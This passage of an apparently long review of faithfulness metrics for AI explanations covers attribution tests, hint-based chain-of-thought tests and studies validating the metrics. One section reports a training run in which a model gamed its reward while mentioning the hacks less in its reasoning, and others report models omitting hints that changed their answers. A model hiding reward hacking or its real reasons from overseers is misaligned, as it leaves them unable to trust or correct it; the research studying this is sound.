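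This solves part of the noise problem. Random attributions are about as disordered after scrambling as before, so they score close to 0. In the experiments, they ranked lower than on the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly lower. Guided Backpropagation moved above plain gradients in the ranking.

The repair adds the assumption that a scrambled model should produce a more disordered explanation. This can fail, as it does for A. With bins one unit wide, two of A's values have their own bins and the other two share one, which gives an entropy of 1.04. After scrambling, −1 and 3 have their own bins and the two values of 0.25 share one, so the entropy is still 1.04. A therefore scores 0, the same as C, even though A changed completely and C didn't change at all. Real heat maps have thousands of pixels, so their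 histograms are less crude than this one of four numbers, but the formula still measures disorder rather than change. If a scrambled network ignored its input entirely, the correct heat map would be blank, with an entropy of 0, and an explainer that produced it would get −1, the lowest possible score.

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the score can also vary with the size of the object and the number of bins. All ten explainers they tested produced at least somewhat different explanations when the weights changed, so all ten pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

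### What a pass can't establish

An explainer that returns A with every sign reversed changes whenever A changes and gets the same rank correlation after scrambling, but it is wrong about the direction of every feature's effect. Passing the randomisation test is therefore not sufficient for faithfulness. The test rules out little beyond explainers that ignore the weights, such as C and D.

Adebayo and colleagues intended the randomisation test as a way to reject explainers that are unsuitable for a task, but researchers sometimes conclude much more when an explainer passes it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its heat maps changed a lot when the weights were random and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Dembinsky and colleagues classify the test as a measure of fidelity, which could encourage this reading.

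Even failing the randomisation test counts against an explainer only if scrambling the model changed how it uses that particular input. Researchers can check part of this by reporting how much both the model's outputs and the explanations changed. They can also use images like the espresso and the baboon, where a trained network and a random one should respond to different things.

A related test, Random Logit, keeps the network's weights unchanged, so it doesn't rely on explanations of a random network that nobody would use. It compares the heat maps for the predicted class and another class on the same image, and gives a better score when they are less similar. But Klotz and colleagues note that two classes can depend on the same part of a satellite image. If a network uses open water as evidence for both "ship" and "harbour", faithful heat maps for the two classes should look alike and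 would therefore score poorly.

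## Faithfulness scores for explanations written in words

Language models can explain their answers in sentences. They may write the explanation after the answer or before it as a chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning that many current models produce). Sentences are easier to read than a list of numbers but harder to score, because an evaluator can't rank them or check that they add up to the output.

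A written explanation can also be factually correct but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, uses "truthfulness" for agreement with the facts and distinguishes it from faithfulness. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to a sum might write out a correct calculation that it didn't use to get the answer.

### Planting a hint

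In the best-known test, researchers plant an influence on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should acknowledge it. The score is

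faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates this with a model that must choose whether 3! is 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model multiplies 1, 2 and 3 and chooses 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes that 3! = 3 and chooses 3, without mentioning the suggestion.

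Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They suggested answers to models and also showed them example questions whose answer was always A. The models' explanations rarely mentioned these influences, even when the influences changed the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time.

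Scores also depend on which cases an evaluator counts. Suppose a hint switches 20 answers out of 100, and the explanation mentions the hint in 5 of those 20. The formula counts only the 20 switched answers, so the score is 25%. If the 80 unaffected answers also count as passes, the score is 85%. Parcalabescu and Frank used the second method when they ran the test on 11 models. GPT-2, the weakest, scored 99% or 100% on three tasks because the hints hardly ever changed its answers.

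Even the stricter formula counts some answers that changed to the hinted option by chance. Any added text may change an unsure model's answer, and with four options, about one in three random changes will be to the hinted one. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the hint may be correct.

### What counts as a mention

Scoring faithfulness also requires deciding whether each explanation acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the method of deciding matters. He gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 questions, each with five kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 switched answers. He scored the same explanations in three ways.

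The method that takes the least compute searches the text for 38 word patterns. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, lists examples such as "professor" followed by "believes" or "suggests". A second version sends every explanation the patterns miss to three language models and takes their majority vote. In the last method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the results for five of the models.

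| Model | Word patterns (%) | Patterns and vote (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when scored by patterns and vote but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 has three published rates, 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%, although the 39% also comes from a different prompt and model version.

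The judges disagreed most about hints in which a professor suggests an answer. Patterns and vote accepted 97.3% of those explanations, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%. They gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases, but two judges who accepted explanations at random at these rates would agree 53.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

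A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected an explanation that the other method accepted. For hints hidden in material about how the answer would be graded, the two overall rates differed by only 2.9 points.

A typical disputed explanation mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The word patterns count this as a mention. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reject it because the text gives the analysis as the reason and treats the professor's suggestion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. But the test includes only cases where the model switched its answer to the hinted option, so the professor's remark probably did matter, and an explanation that credits only the chemistry misdescribes how the model reached its answer.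 The stricter reading is therefore closer to faithfulness, though the looser one may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that an outside influence was present.

That doesn't make Claude Sonnet 4 a reliable judge. It accepted a phrase as vague as "the expected format" as an acknowledgement when the hint was in the question's metadata. Young had no human verdicts to check any of the methods against. His word-pattern figures also need some caution, since the rates he gives for each kind of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. He recommends reporting a range from at least two judges, which is cheap, since running Claude Sonnet 4 on the whole dataset cost $48.99.

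### Influences that nobody planted

A high score on the hint test shows that a model acknowledges the kinds of hints researchers planted. It is weak evidence that the model would also acknowledge influences nobody planted, such as an applicant's name or the order of the options. A professor's suggestion is also easy to put into words, but a model may have no way to report a subtler influence. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that nobody should expect a model to mention a feature it doesn't recognise. Leaving out that feature would make the explanation incomplete, but wouldn't be evidence that the model was hiding it.

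A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still be faithful, as Zaman and Srivastava argue in a December 2025 paper that Young cites. For instance, a hint might lead a model to examine option B first and find an argument for it, and that argument might then decide its choice. The written steps would be the ones that led to the answer, although the reader wouldn't learn why the model started with B.

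The test also needs reasoning that people can read. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. If they are right, a hint could influence the part of Astra's reasoning that isn't written out.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank make a more general objection, which applies to the hint test and most other tests of written explanations. Researchers run these tests by changing the input and comparing the outputs, without looking at what happens inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests therefore measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's answers and explanations fit together. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answer by one process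 and a matching explanation by another, perhaps without the two sharing any parameters.

They support the argument by running existing tests on the same models and data. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2-7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. This is good evidence that the tests don't all measure the same quality, but at least one of them could still measure faithfulness.

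The objection is much stronger against a pass than against a failure. If adding a hint changes the model's answer, an explanation that denies the hint's influence is wrong, and we can establish this without inspecting the model's parameters. Deletion scores for attributions rely on the same kind of evidence. A pass is weaker evidence of faithfulness because the model may have mentioned the hint for reasons unrelated to its effect on the answer.

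Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require a hint. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. If aᵢ and eᵢ are the two contributions of word i, each scaled by the total, the score is the cosine similarity

CC-SHAP = Σ aᵢeᵢ / ( √Σ aᵢ² × √Σ eᵢ² )

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose four words contribute to the answer in the proportions of explanation A of the small model, (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). If they contribute to the explanation in the same proportions, the score is 1. If the proportions are reversed, it is 0.1875/0.34375, or about 0.55.

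CC-SHAP gives a continuous score and needs no judge to interpret the text. It gets closer to the model's workings than a comparison of outputs does, but Parcalabescu and Frank accept that it still measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. It also compares only which words mattered, not the claims made about them in the explanation. "I followed the professor" and "I ignored the professor" could get similar scores despite contradicting each other, because both could depend heavily on the sentence about the professor.

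### Editing a model to fix the right explanation

Whether a test that uses only outputs can detect unfaithful explanations is partly an empirical question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) investigated it in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing the facts a model had learned, so that they knew which explanation should be faithful.

Suppose one copy of a model believes that Berlin is the capital of France, and another believes that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no, but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good metric, applied to the first copy, should give this explanation a higher score than the one about London. Zaman and Srivastava's measure, diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which it does:

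diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Choosing at random gives 0.5. The main experiments used prompts edited by adding false facts, and explanations written to fit those facts. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions.

Several of the metrics they tested come from Lanham and colleagues (2023), who damage the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model apparently didn't rely on its written reasoning. Paraphrasing the chain of thought, by contrast, should not change the answer, because the meaning stays the same. The table gives the range over the eight combinations of task and model.

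| Metric | What the evaluator does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error into the reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | Compares the words that mattered | 0.318 | 0.939 |
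| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Compares the words that mattered | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word and looks for it in the explanation | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No metric was significantly better than chance in all eight combinations. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight and significantly so in five, but even at its best it picked the wrong explanation, or neither, in 39% of pairs. The filler-token metric scored 0.824 for Qwen on fact-checking but only 0.280 for Gemma on the same task. No metric was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions.

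The highest scores in the table, both CC-SHAP results of about 0.9, are also the least trustworthy. They come from Gemma on the analogy task, where the edits seem to have failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how often the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but in less than half of the analogy pairs. A model edited to stop treating Paris as the capital of France may well continue to do so, and the explanation labelled faithful would then be mislabelled.

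The scores near zero have a different cause. Simulatability and counterfactual edits can take only a few values, so both explanations in a pair usually get the same score, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. For example, if an adjective is inserted at random into the question, neither of the prepared explanations about Berlin and London is likely to contain it. Zaman and Srivastava found that yes-or-no versions of the other metrics also did much worse than continuous ones. The score for filler tokens, for example, fell from 0.824 to 0.008 for Qwen on fact-checking. Ties probably explain much of this. A metric that rarely separates two explanations isn't useful for choosing between them, but it is less harmful than one that regularly picks the wrong one.

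Zaman and Srivastava also edited Qwen's parameters directly, which lowered the scores overall but left a similar pattern. Larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, brought no consistent improvement. They did not try the hint test. The most similar metric they tried was counterfactual edits, but a tie between two prepared texts gives little evidence of how well the hint test works when a model writes its own explanation.

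Given these poor results, anyone who reports one of these scores as faithfulness can't assume that it separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, even in simple cases. The results don't prove Parcalabescu and Frank right in principle, since a better test that uses only outputs might still tell them apart.

### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law says that a metric that works at first can stop working once developers try to improve their scores on it. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. A system must answer a question from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one with the overlap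 between its selected sentences and those chosen by people.

One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. People had marked two sentences as the explanation. A system answered correctly but selected only one of them, along with an irrelevant sentence. Half of the sentences it selected were correct, and it found half of the correct sentences, so its F1 for the explanation was 0.5. The sentence it missed states the desert's area. If it had selected that sentence instead of the other marked one, it would have scored the same, although its explanation would have been much more useful for checking the answer.

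Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate explanations from ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. When they analyzed the real systems in 12-month windows, the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings fell over time from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative. They conclude that joint F1 lost its validity as developers competed on it.

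The decline fits Goodhart's law, but with only ten systems over several years, each window contains just a few. The later systems may also have been more alike, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had exploited the score. The crowdworkers rated how helpful the explanations seemed, so the study is about usefulness to readers rather than faithfulness. For free-text explanations, Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Kayser and colleagues (2021) in which even the best of ten automatic scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.29).

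A training run at Google provides more direct evidence about faithfulness. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

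Suppose the 26% increase means that hacks rose from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although its behaviour had got worse.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

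Training a model to acknowledge hints could fail in the same way. The model might learn to credit every hint it sees, and would then get a perfect score on the hint test. Evaluators could detect this by also reporting how often the model credits a hint that did not change its answer.

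## What happens when the metrics themselves are tested

Zaman and Srivastava could test metrics against known right answers because they had edited the models themselves. Researchers who test attribution metrics rarely have such answers, so they look for indirect signs that a metric may be flawed. They check whether it ranks explainers consistently, how its scores change with noise and damage, and whether it agrees with other metrics for the same quality. Some also check whether explanations with good scores help people.

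### Consistency from one image to the next

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their statistics from psychology, where researchers use them to check whether different people score the same tests in the same way. In their analogy, each explainer is a test given to the network, and each image is a rater who scores the tests. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and explained its outputs for all 10,000 test images. They used four explainers: gradient times input, SHAP, sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient) and deep Taylor decomposition, which gives only positive attributions. An edge detector served as a control.

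They scored the heat maps with AOPC, the deletion score, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. One version started with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. They also used the correlation proposed by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, for which they removed one pixel at a time.

To find out whether a metric ranks the explainers in the same order on every image, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

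α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Suppose three explainers rank in the same order on two images, except that the top two swap places. Measured by squared differences in rank, the average disagreement is 0.67 between an explainer's own two ranks and 1.6 across all pairs of the six ranks. Alpha is then 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

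| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

(The colours are what replaced the removed pixels. The AOPC figures are for 100 removed pixels.)

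Even the best result, 0.48, is well below the usual minimum, and it is that high partly because this metric ranked the edge detector low fairly consistently. The average scores were still very precise because they covered 10,000 images. A researcher can therefore establish which explainer scores best on average without being able to predict which will score best on the next image.

A low alpha doesn't prove that the metric is flawed. SHAP might be more faithful than gradient times input on one image and less faithful on another, in which case even a perfect metric would rank them inconsistently. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the model, the explainer and the metric are very hard to separate.

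Another of their statistics, the correlation between different explainers' scores across images, is even harder to interpret. With the edge detector left out, the average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the one-pixel correlation. High values may not be a good sign, although the analogy with psychology suggests they are. If the network loses confidence easily on some photographs, whichever pixels are removed, every explainer will score well on them, and the correlation will reflect the photographs rather than the explanations.

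### Opposite rankings from the same deletion test

The two versions of AOPC ranked the explainers in nearly opposite orders. They should agree, since a good heat map ranks both the important and the unimportant pixels correctly. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input or SHAP scored best, depending on the replacement colour. When the least important were replaced first, the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored best and gradient times input scored worst.

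Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas in the mean colour removes little that the network needs. The second applies to explainers that give negative attributions, for which "least important first" means most negative first. Removing a pixel that counts against the predicted class should raise the output, but on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so the output could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower, these explainers did beat a random order.

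The table shows how the metrics correlated across images. Each range covers the four explainers and the edge detector.

| Pair of metrics | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel correlation and AOPC, most important first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| One-pixel correlation and AOPC, least important first | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most important first and least important first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| AOPC, most important first, with random colours and with the mean colour | 0.57 | 0.77 |

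These appear to be correlations of the raw scores. If so, the negative values show slight agreement, because a low score is good when the least important pixels are replaced first. The 0.77 for SHAP in the third row then shows strong disagreement, since SHAP tends to look good by one version on the same images where it looks bad by the other. Photographs on which the network loses confidence easily would produce this pattern. Only the last row shows clear agreement, and it compares a metric with itself under a different replacement colour.

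These results all come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are, and advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own models.

### Small noise and large damage

MetaQuantus tests a metric by disturbing either the image, by adding noise, or the network, by multiplying every weight by a random number. It then generates an explanation for the disturbed case and scores it with the metric. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) requires the scores to stay about the same when the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, and to get worse when it is large enough to change the class.

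Four numbers between 0 and 1 go into the result:

- a: the average p-value from a test of whether small disturbances shifted the scores
- b: the share of explainers' ranks that small disturbances left unchanged
- c: 1 minus the average p-value for large disturbances
- d: the share of scores that got worse after large disturbances

The overall score is (a + b + c + d) / 4. For pixel flipping on ImageNet photographs, with the network's weights disturbed, the score is (0.515 + 0.719 + 1.000 + 0.863) / 4 = 0.774. The table lists the results for ten metrics, averaged over both kinds of disturbance.

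| Metric | Quality | Ranks unchanged by small noise (b) | Scores worse after large damage (d) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gini index | Complexity | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | Complexity | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Robustness | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
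| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Pointing game | Localisation | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Share of attribution inside the outline | Localisation | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Model randomisation test | Randomisation | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Random Logit | Randomisation | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Two simple controls make these scores easier to judge. A metric that gave every explanation a score of 7 would be perfectly stable but would never react to changes, so it would get (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. One that returned new random numbers each time would get about 0.46 with three explainers, as in this experiment. Faithfulness correlation got 0.48, which is between the two. Its ranks stayed the same under small noise 34% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, possibly because it calculates its score from randomly chosen subsets of features.

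The top of the scale is also hard to reach. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the p-value averages about 0.5, so the first number will average at most about 0.5 for a metric with any randomness of its own, however little the noise affects it. Entropy got only about 0.2 for this number even though none of its ranks changed, probably because the noise shifted nearly all its scores very slightly in the same direction, which the statistical test picks up.

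A more basic difficulty is that a good metric's score shouldn't always change when the model or input is damaged. Suppose we scramble the small model into −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄, as in the randomisation test. B, which is gradient times input, becomes (−1, 3, 0.5, 0.5). These numbers again equal how much the output falls when each feature is removed alone, so the one-feature correlation is 1 before and after scrambling. This is correct, since B describes the scrambled model as well as it described the original, but MetaQuantus would rate the metric lower because its score didn't change. Complexity metrics have the same problem, since an explanation of a ruined photograph may be just as short as an explanation of the original.

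The reaction test is more informative for localisation. After large damage, the pointing game gave only 11% of the explanations a worse score. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large outlines, which almost any heat map will hit. They also caution that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid.

### Reliable metrics that favour random numbers

Klotz and colleagues used MetaQuantus to choose metrics for satellite images, and their results show why this caution is needed. They tested ten metrics on three datasets, scoring heat maps from five real explainers and heat maps made of random numbers. Any sensible metric should rank the random maps last. The table gives each metric's average MetaQuantus score and the random maps' rank out of six.

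| Metric | MetaQuantus score | Place of random maps on the three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.79 | 5th, 4th, 5th |
| Average sensitivity | 0.68 | 3rd, 1st, 1st |
| Efficient randomisation test | 0.68 | joint 4th, 4th, 5th |
| Entropy | 0.63 | last on all three |
| Random Logit | 0.60 | 1st on all three |
| Deletion by segment | 0.60 | last on all three |
| Gini index | 0.57 | last on all three |
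| Correlation with falls in certainty | 0.56 | last on all three |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.52 | last on all three |
| Top-k intersection | 0.51 | last, last, joint 4th |

The three metrics with the highest MetaQuantus scores each ranked the random maps above at least one real explainer on every dataset. Average sensitivity, which is supposed to reward explanations that stay the same, ranked the random maps above all five real explainers on two datasets. Both faithfulness metrics had middling MetaQuantus scores but always ranked the random maps last. Klotz and colleagues conclude that robustness metrics are the most reliable for satellite images. This is true in the sense that MetaQuantus measures, but it would be a mistake to choose an explainer on that basis.

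The two localisation metrics score about the same as the dummy metric that always returns 7, and on images that show only one type of land, they too return a constant value.

MetaQuantus seems more useful for comparing different settings of one metric, where most of its peculiarities affect each setting equally. For deletion by segment on multispectral images, Klotz and colleagues got a score of 0.75 when they replaced segments with the mean value, starting with the least important. When they started with the most important, they got 0.64 with the mean value, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with random values. This fits their advice to remove the least important pixels first.

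### When metrics agree

Researchers can also compare metrics with one another. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly in the 2023 M4 benchmark. A larger comparison, *DocXEval* (October 2026), had more encouraging results. It scored 13 explainers with 17 metrics, using four models and eight datasets of documents such as forms and receipts.

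Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other: AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, a second correlation-based score, and the area between the curves for removing the most and the least important features first. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with these (about 0.5 to 0.65). Monotonicity and Infidelity were of no use. Monotonicity is 1 only if the output moves in the same direction at every step, so slight noise reduced it to 0 in most cases. Infidelity, calculated with random noise instead of a baseline value, was nearly the same for almost every explainer.

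The complexity metrics fell into two groups. Entropy, the Gini index and a third formula that uses only the attributions correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity, which also uses the model, was at best very weakly related to them. The same split appeared in the small model, where C was the simplest explanation by entropy and the Gini index but not by effective complexity. "Complexity" refers to at least two different measurements here, and their disagreement doesn't mean either is unreliable.

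The agreement among faithfulness metrics in *DocXEval* looks very different from what Tomsett and colleagues found, but they compared scores for single images from one explainer at a time. *DocXEval* compared rankings of 13 explainers, some of which did badly on most metrics. Different metrics can easily all rank a bad explainer below the good ones and still rank two good ones in different orders.

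The five metrics that agreed all removed the same groups of words and image patches and replaced them with the same baseline values, so any fault in the removal would affect all five. The explainers used these baseline values too. Occlusion and Feature Ablation, which remove features much as these metrics do, were among the best on faithfulness. Jacobs and Wallach warned about this situation with arrest records. Agreement between a deletion score and a test that removes nothing would be stronger evidence.

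Metrics with different names can also overlap in what they measure. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) describe an explainer by whether its attributions avoid noise and whether they differ between classes. They report that pixel flipping and entropy each partly capture the trade-off between these properties. However, their own combined metric can give the same score to a correct explainer and one that mixes up the classes. With two features and two classes, an explainer that correctly credits only the first feature for the first class and only the second feature for the second scores 1.41, as does one that swaps the two classes.

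### Heat maps and people's decisions

When explanations are meant to help people make decisions, researchers can measure whether the decisions improve. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with the label a network had assigned and its confidence score, and asked them whether the label was right.

Some people saw nothing else. Others also saw a heat map from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence high. A third kind of heat map came from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a picture and ignores the network. A final group saw three similar photographs from the training data with the same label. One third of the photographs people judged contained tiny alterations designed to make the network fail. The table shows how often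 people were right.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday photographs (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The differences between the three kinds of heat map on everyday photographs were not statistically significant. Heat maps did help when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur. Accuracy was then 80.8% for the network alone, 84.8% for people who saw only its label and confidence, and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heat map. But the map of the most prominent object helped too, so the benefit may have come from directing people's attention to the object, which a map can do without faithfully explaining the network.

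To test whether metrics could predict this usefulness, Nguyen and colleagues calculated three localisation scores for the GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation maps of 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. One was the pointing game, and the other two measured how well the map overlapped a hand-drawn box around the object. For GradCAM on everyday photographs, these scores correlated at 0.15 to 0.22 with the accuracy of the people who saw the maps. In the other three combinations of explainer and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

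These weak correlations count against using localisation scores to predict usefulness, but the experiment probably exaggerates the weakness. Only about two people judged each combination of photograph and heat map, so the accuracy of their answers was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and even a perfect metric would correlate poorly with such a rough measure. The correct answer was "yes" for all these photographs, so the analysis can't show whether better heat maps help people catch mistakes. The study didn't include deletion scores or any other faithfulness metric, so it can't show whether those would predict usefulness better.

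### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Liedeker and colleagues compared metrics with people's opinions instead of their decisions. They studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. For example, a model might have classed a mushroom as poisonous if its smell had been different. They generated 85 such explanations for models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

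They also calculated seven standard metrics, including the number of features changed, the size of the change, and the distance from real examples in the training data. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (0.31). The trust score compares the altered input's distance from examples of its new class with its distance from examples of other classes. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

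Some of these near-zero figures combine opposite patterns. For mushrooms, several metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with ratings such as satisfaction, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity levels, some correlations were between 0.37 and 0.52, which they interpret as a preference for more comprehensive explanations. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. The direction of these preferences is less certain than their size, because 1 was the most favourable rating. Unless the ratings were reversed before the analysis, the correlations imply the opposite preferences.

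Combining the metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics and used several kinds of statistical model to predict the ratings. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best. The best combination reached 0.33 in the example they describe in most detail, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations.

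With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, a model with several predictors will tend to fit noise, so the small sample partly explains the poor predictions. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more within one dataset. The study is therefore good evidence that none of these metrics can replace people's ratings across all three subjects, but it could easily have missed a weaker relationship. Individual raters also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well any formula could predict their ratings.

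### Empty explanations that satisfy people

Human ratings, the standard in comparisons like this, also need validating. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested them using deliberately empty explanations. Their 189 participants chose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. One group practised without explanations, and the other two received explanations from an "AI agent" after each answer.

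For example, if the best age to file was 70, the useful explanation was that the person would live a long time and should file later to get larger monthly payments. The empty explanation was only that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run, which the participant already knew from the answer on the screen. All the participants then took a test without help.

| Group | Average error on the test (years) |
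|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 |
| Useful explanations | 2.52 |

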